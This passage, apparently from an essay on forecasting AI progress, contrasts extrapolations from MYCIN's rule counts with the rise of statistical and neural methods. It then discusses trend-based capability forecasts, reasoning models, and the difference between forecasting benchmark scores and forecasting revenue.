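The forecast would have missed the slump that followed, when sales fell and attendance at AI conferences declined from its 1986 peak until about 1999. It would also have been wrong about how far a single program could grow. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 in 1978. A straight line through those two figures gives about 2,600 rules in 1999, and an exponential curve gives about 305,000. The number stayed at almost 500 because the group stopped work. Its physicians were leaving and its grants were running out, which no one could have predicted from the rule counts.

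An extrapolation made in 1975 would have been most wrong about method. Some of the work that later displaced hand-written knowledge was already under way, but a survey of AI could easily have left it out. IBM did not regard Fred Jelinek's statistical work on speech as AI. His group needed huge amounts of machine-readable text, which was hard to find, and got 100 million words from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. In the late 1980s IBM extended the approach to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had moved into the mainstream of language research.

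Neural networks were even easier to overlook, because they seemed to have failed. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize images from a 400-pixel camera by adjusting 512 weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognize only a limited range of patterns. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, and by 1996 commercial machines were using a network from Bell Labs to read the digits on checks. Probability also returned to expert systems. Judea Pearl's 1988 book described networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives, a more principled method than MYCIN's certainty factors.

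The forecaster would also have been partly right about hand-built programs, since some remained in use. SYSTRAN, a translation system that began with dictionaries in 1968, still ran a popular web service in 2012, though by then Google and Microsoft were translating with statistical methods.

A forecaster who knew about Jelinek's work could have done better by 1984. Jelinek's system then needed a mainframe and a whole night to process each sentence. If a night is ten hours and a usable program must take ten seconds, the system had to become 3,600 times as fast, which is nearly twelve doublings. Addition speed had doubled every 2.4 years between 1951 and 1974, and at that rate the improvement would take about 28 years, until 2012. Usable dictation programs for home computers were on sale by the end of the 1990s. The forecast would have been more than ten years late, but it would have identified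 the right method and the main obstacle, both of which the forecast based on MYCIN's rules would have got wrong.

### Extrapolations that hold up

Extending a trend can be a good way to forecast. In the tournament of 2022, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple formula that continued each current trend, and even the median of all participants did not clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. But people could also measure and agree on the outcomes of these questions, which they cannot do for "progress from checkers to medicine".

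Ho and colleagues tried to provide such a measure for AI with their capability scale. Because the scale includes many models, they could estimate a rate of progress of 0.55 units a year, with a range from 0.45 to 0.67. If the trend continued for three years, to October 2028, capability would rise by about 1.65 units, three times the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. They translate this result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide because the time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so a small error in the rate of progress leads to a large error in the time horizon after three years.

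The trend also depends on the method staying the same. A forecaster who extended it in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because companies then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Looking back, Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to about April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. Such a change is hard to detect while it is happening. In simulations with no acceleration, their detection method found one 38 percent of the time.

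A forecast can state the condition it depends on. In 1975, for example, it would have been sound to predict that programs would be narrow and expensive to maintain in 2000 if they still depended on hand-written rules. Stating that condition would also have alerted readers to watch for other methods.

Capability and use need separate forecasts, because errors in the two can go in opposite directions. A forecaster in 1979 who expected hospitals to adopt MYCIN because of its test scores would have overestimated its use. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores for 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue.

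Use also has more than one measure. The annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. The survey's respondents had expected about 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year, but about 0.6 percent did.
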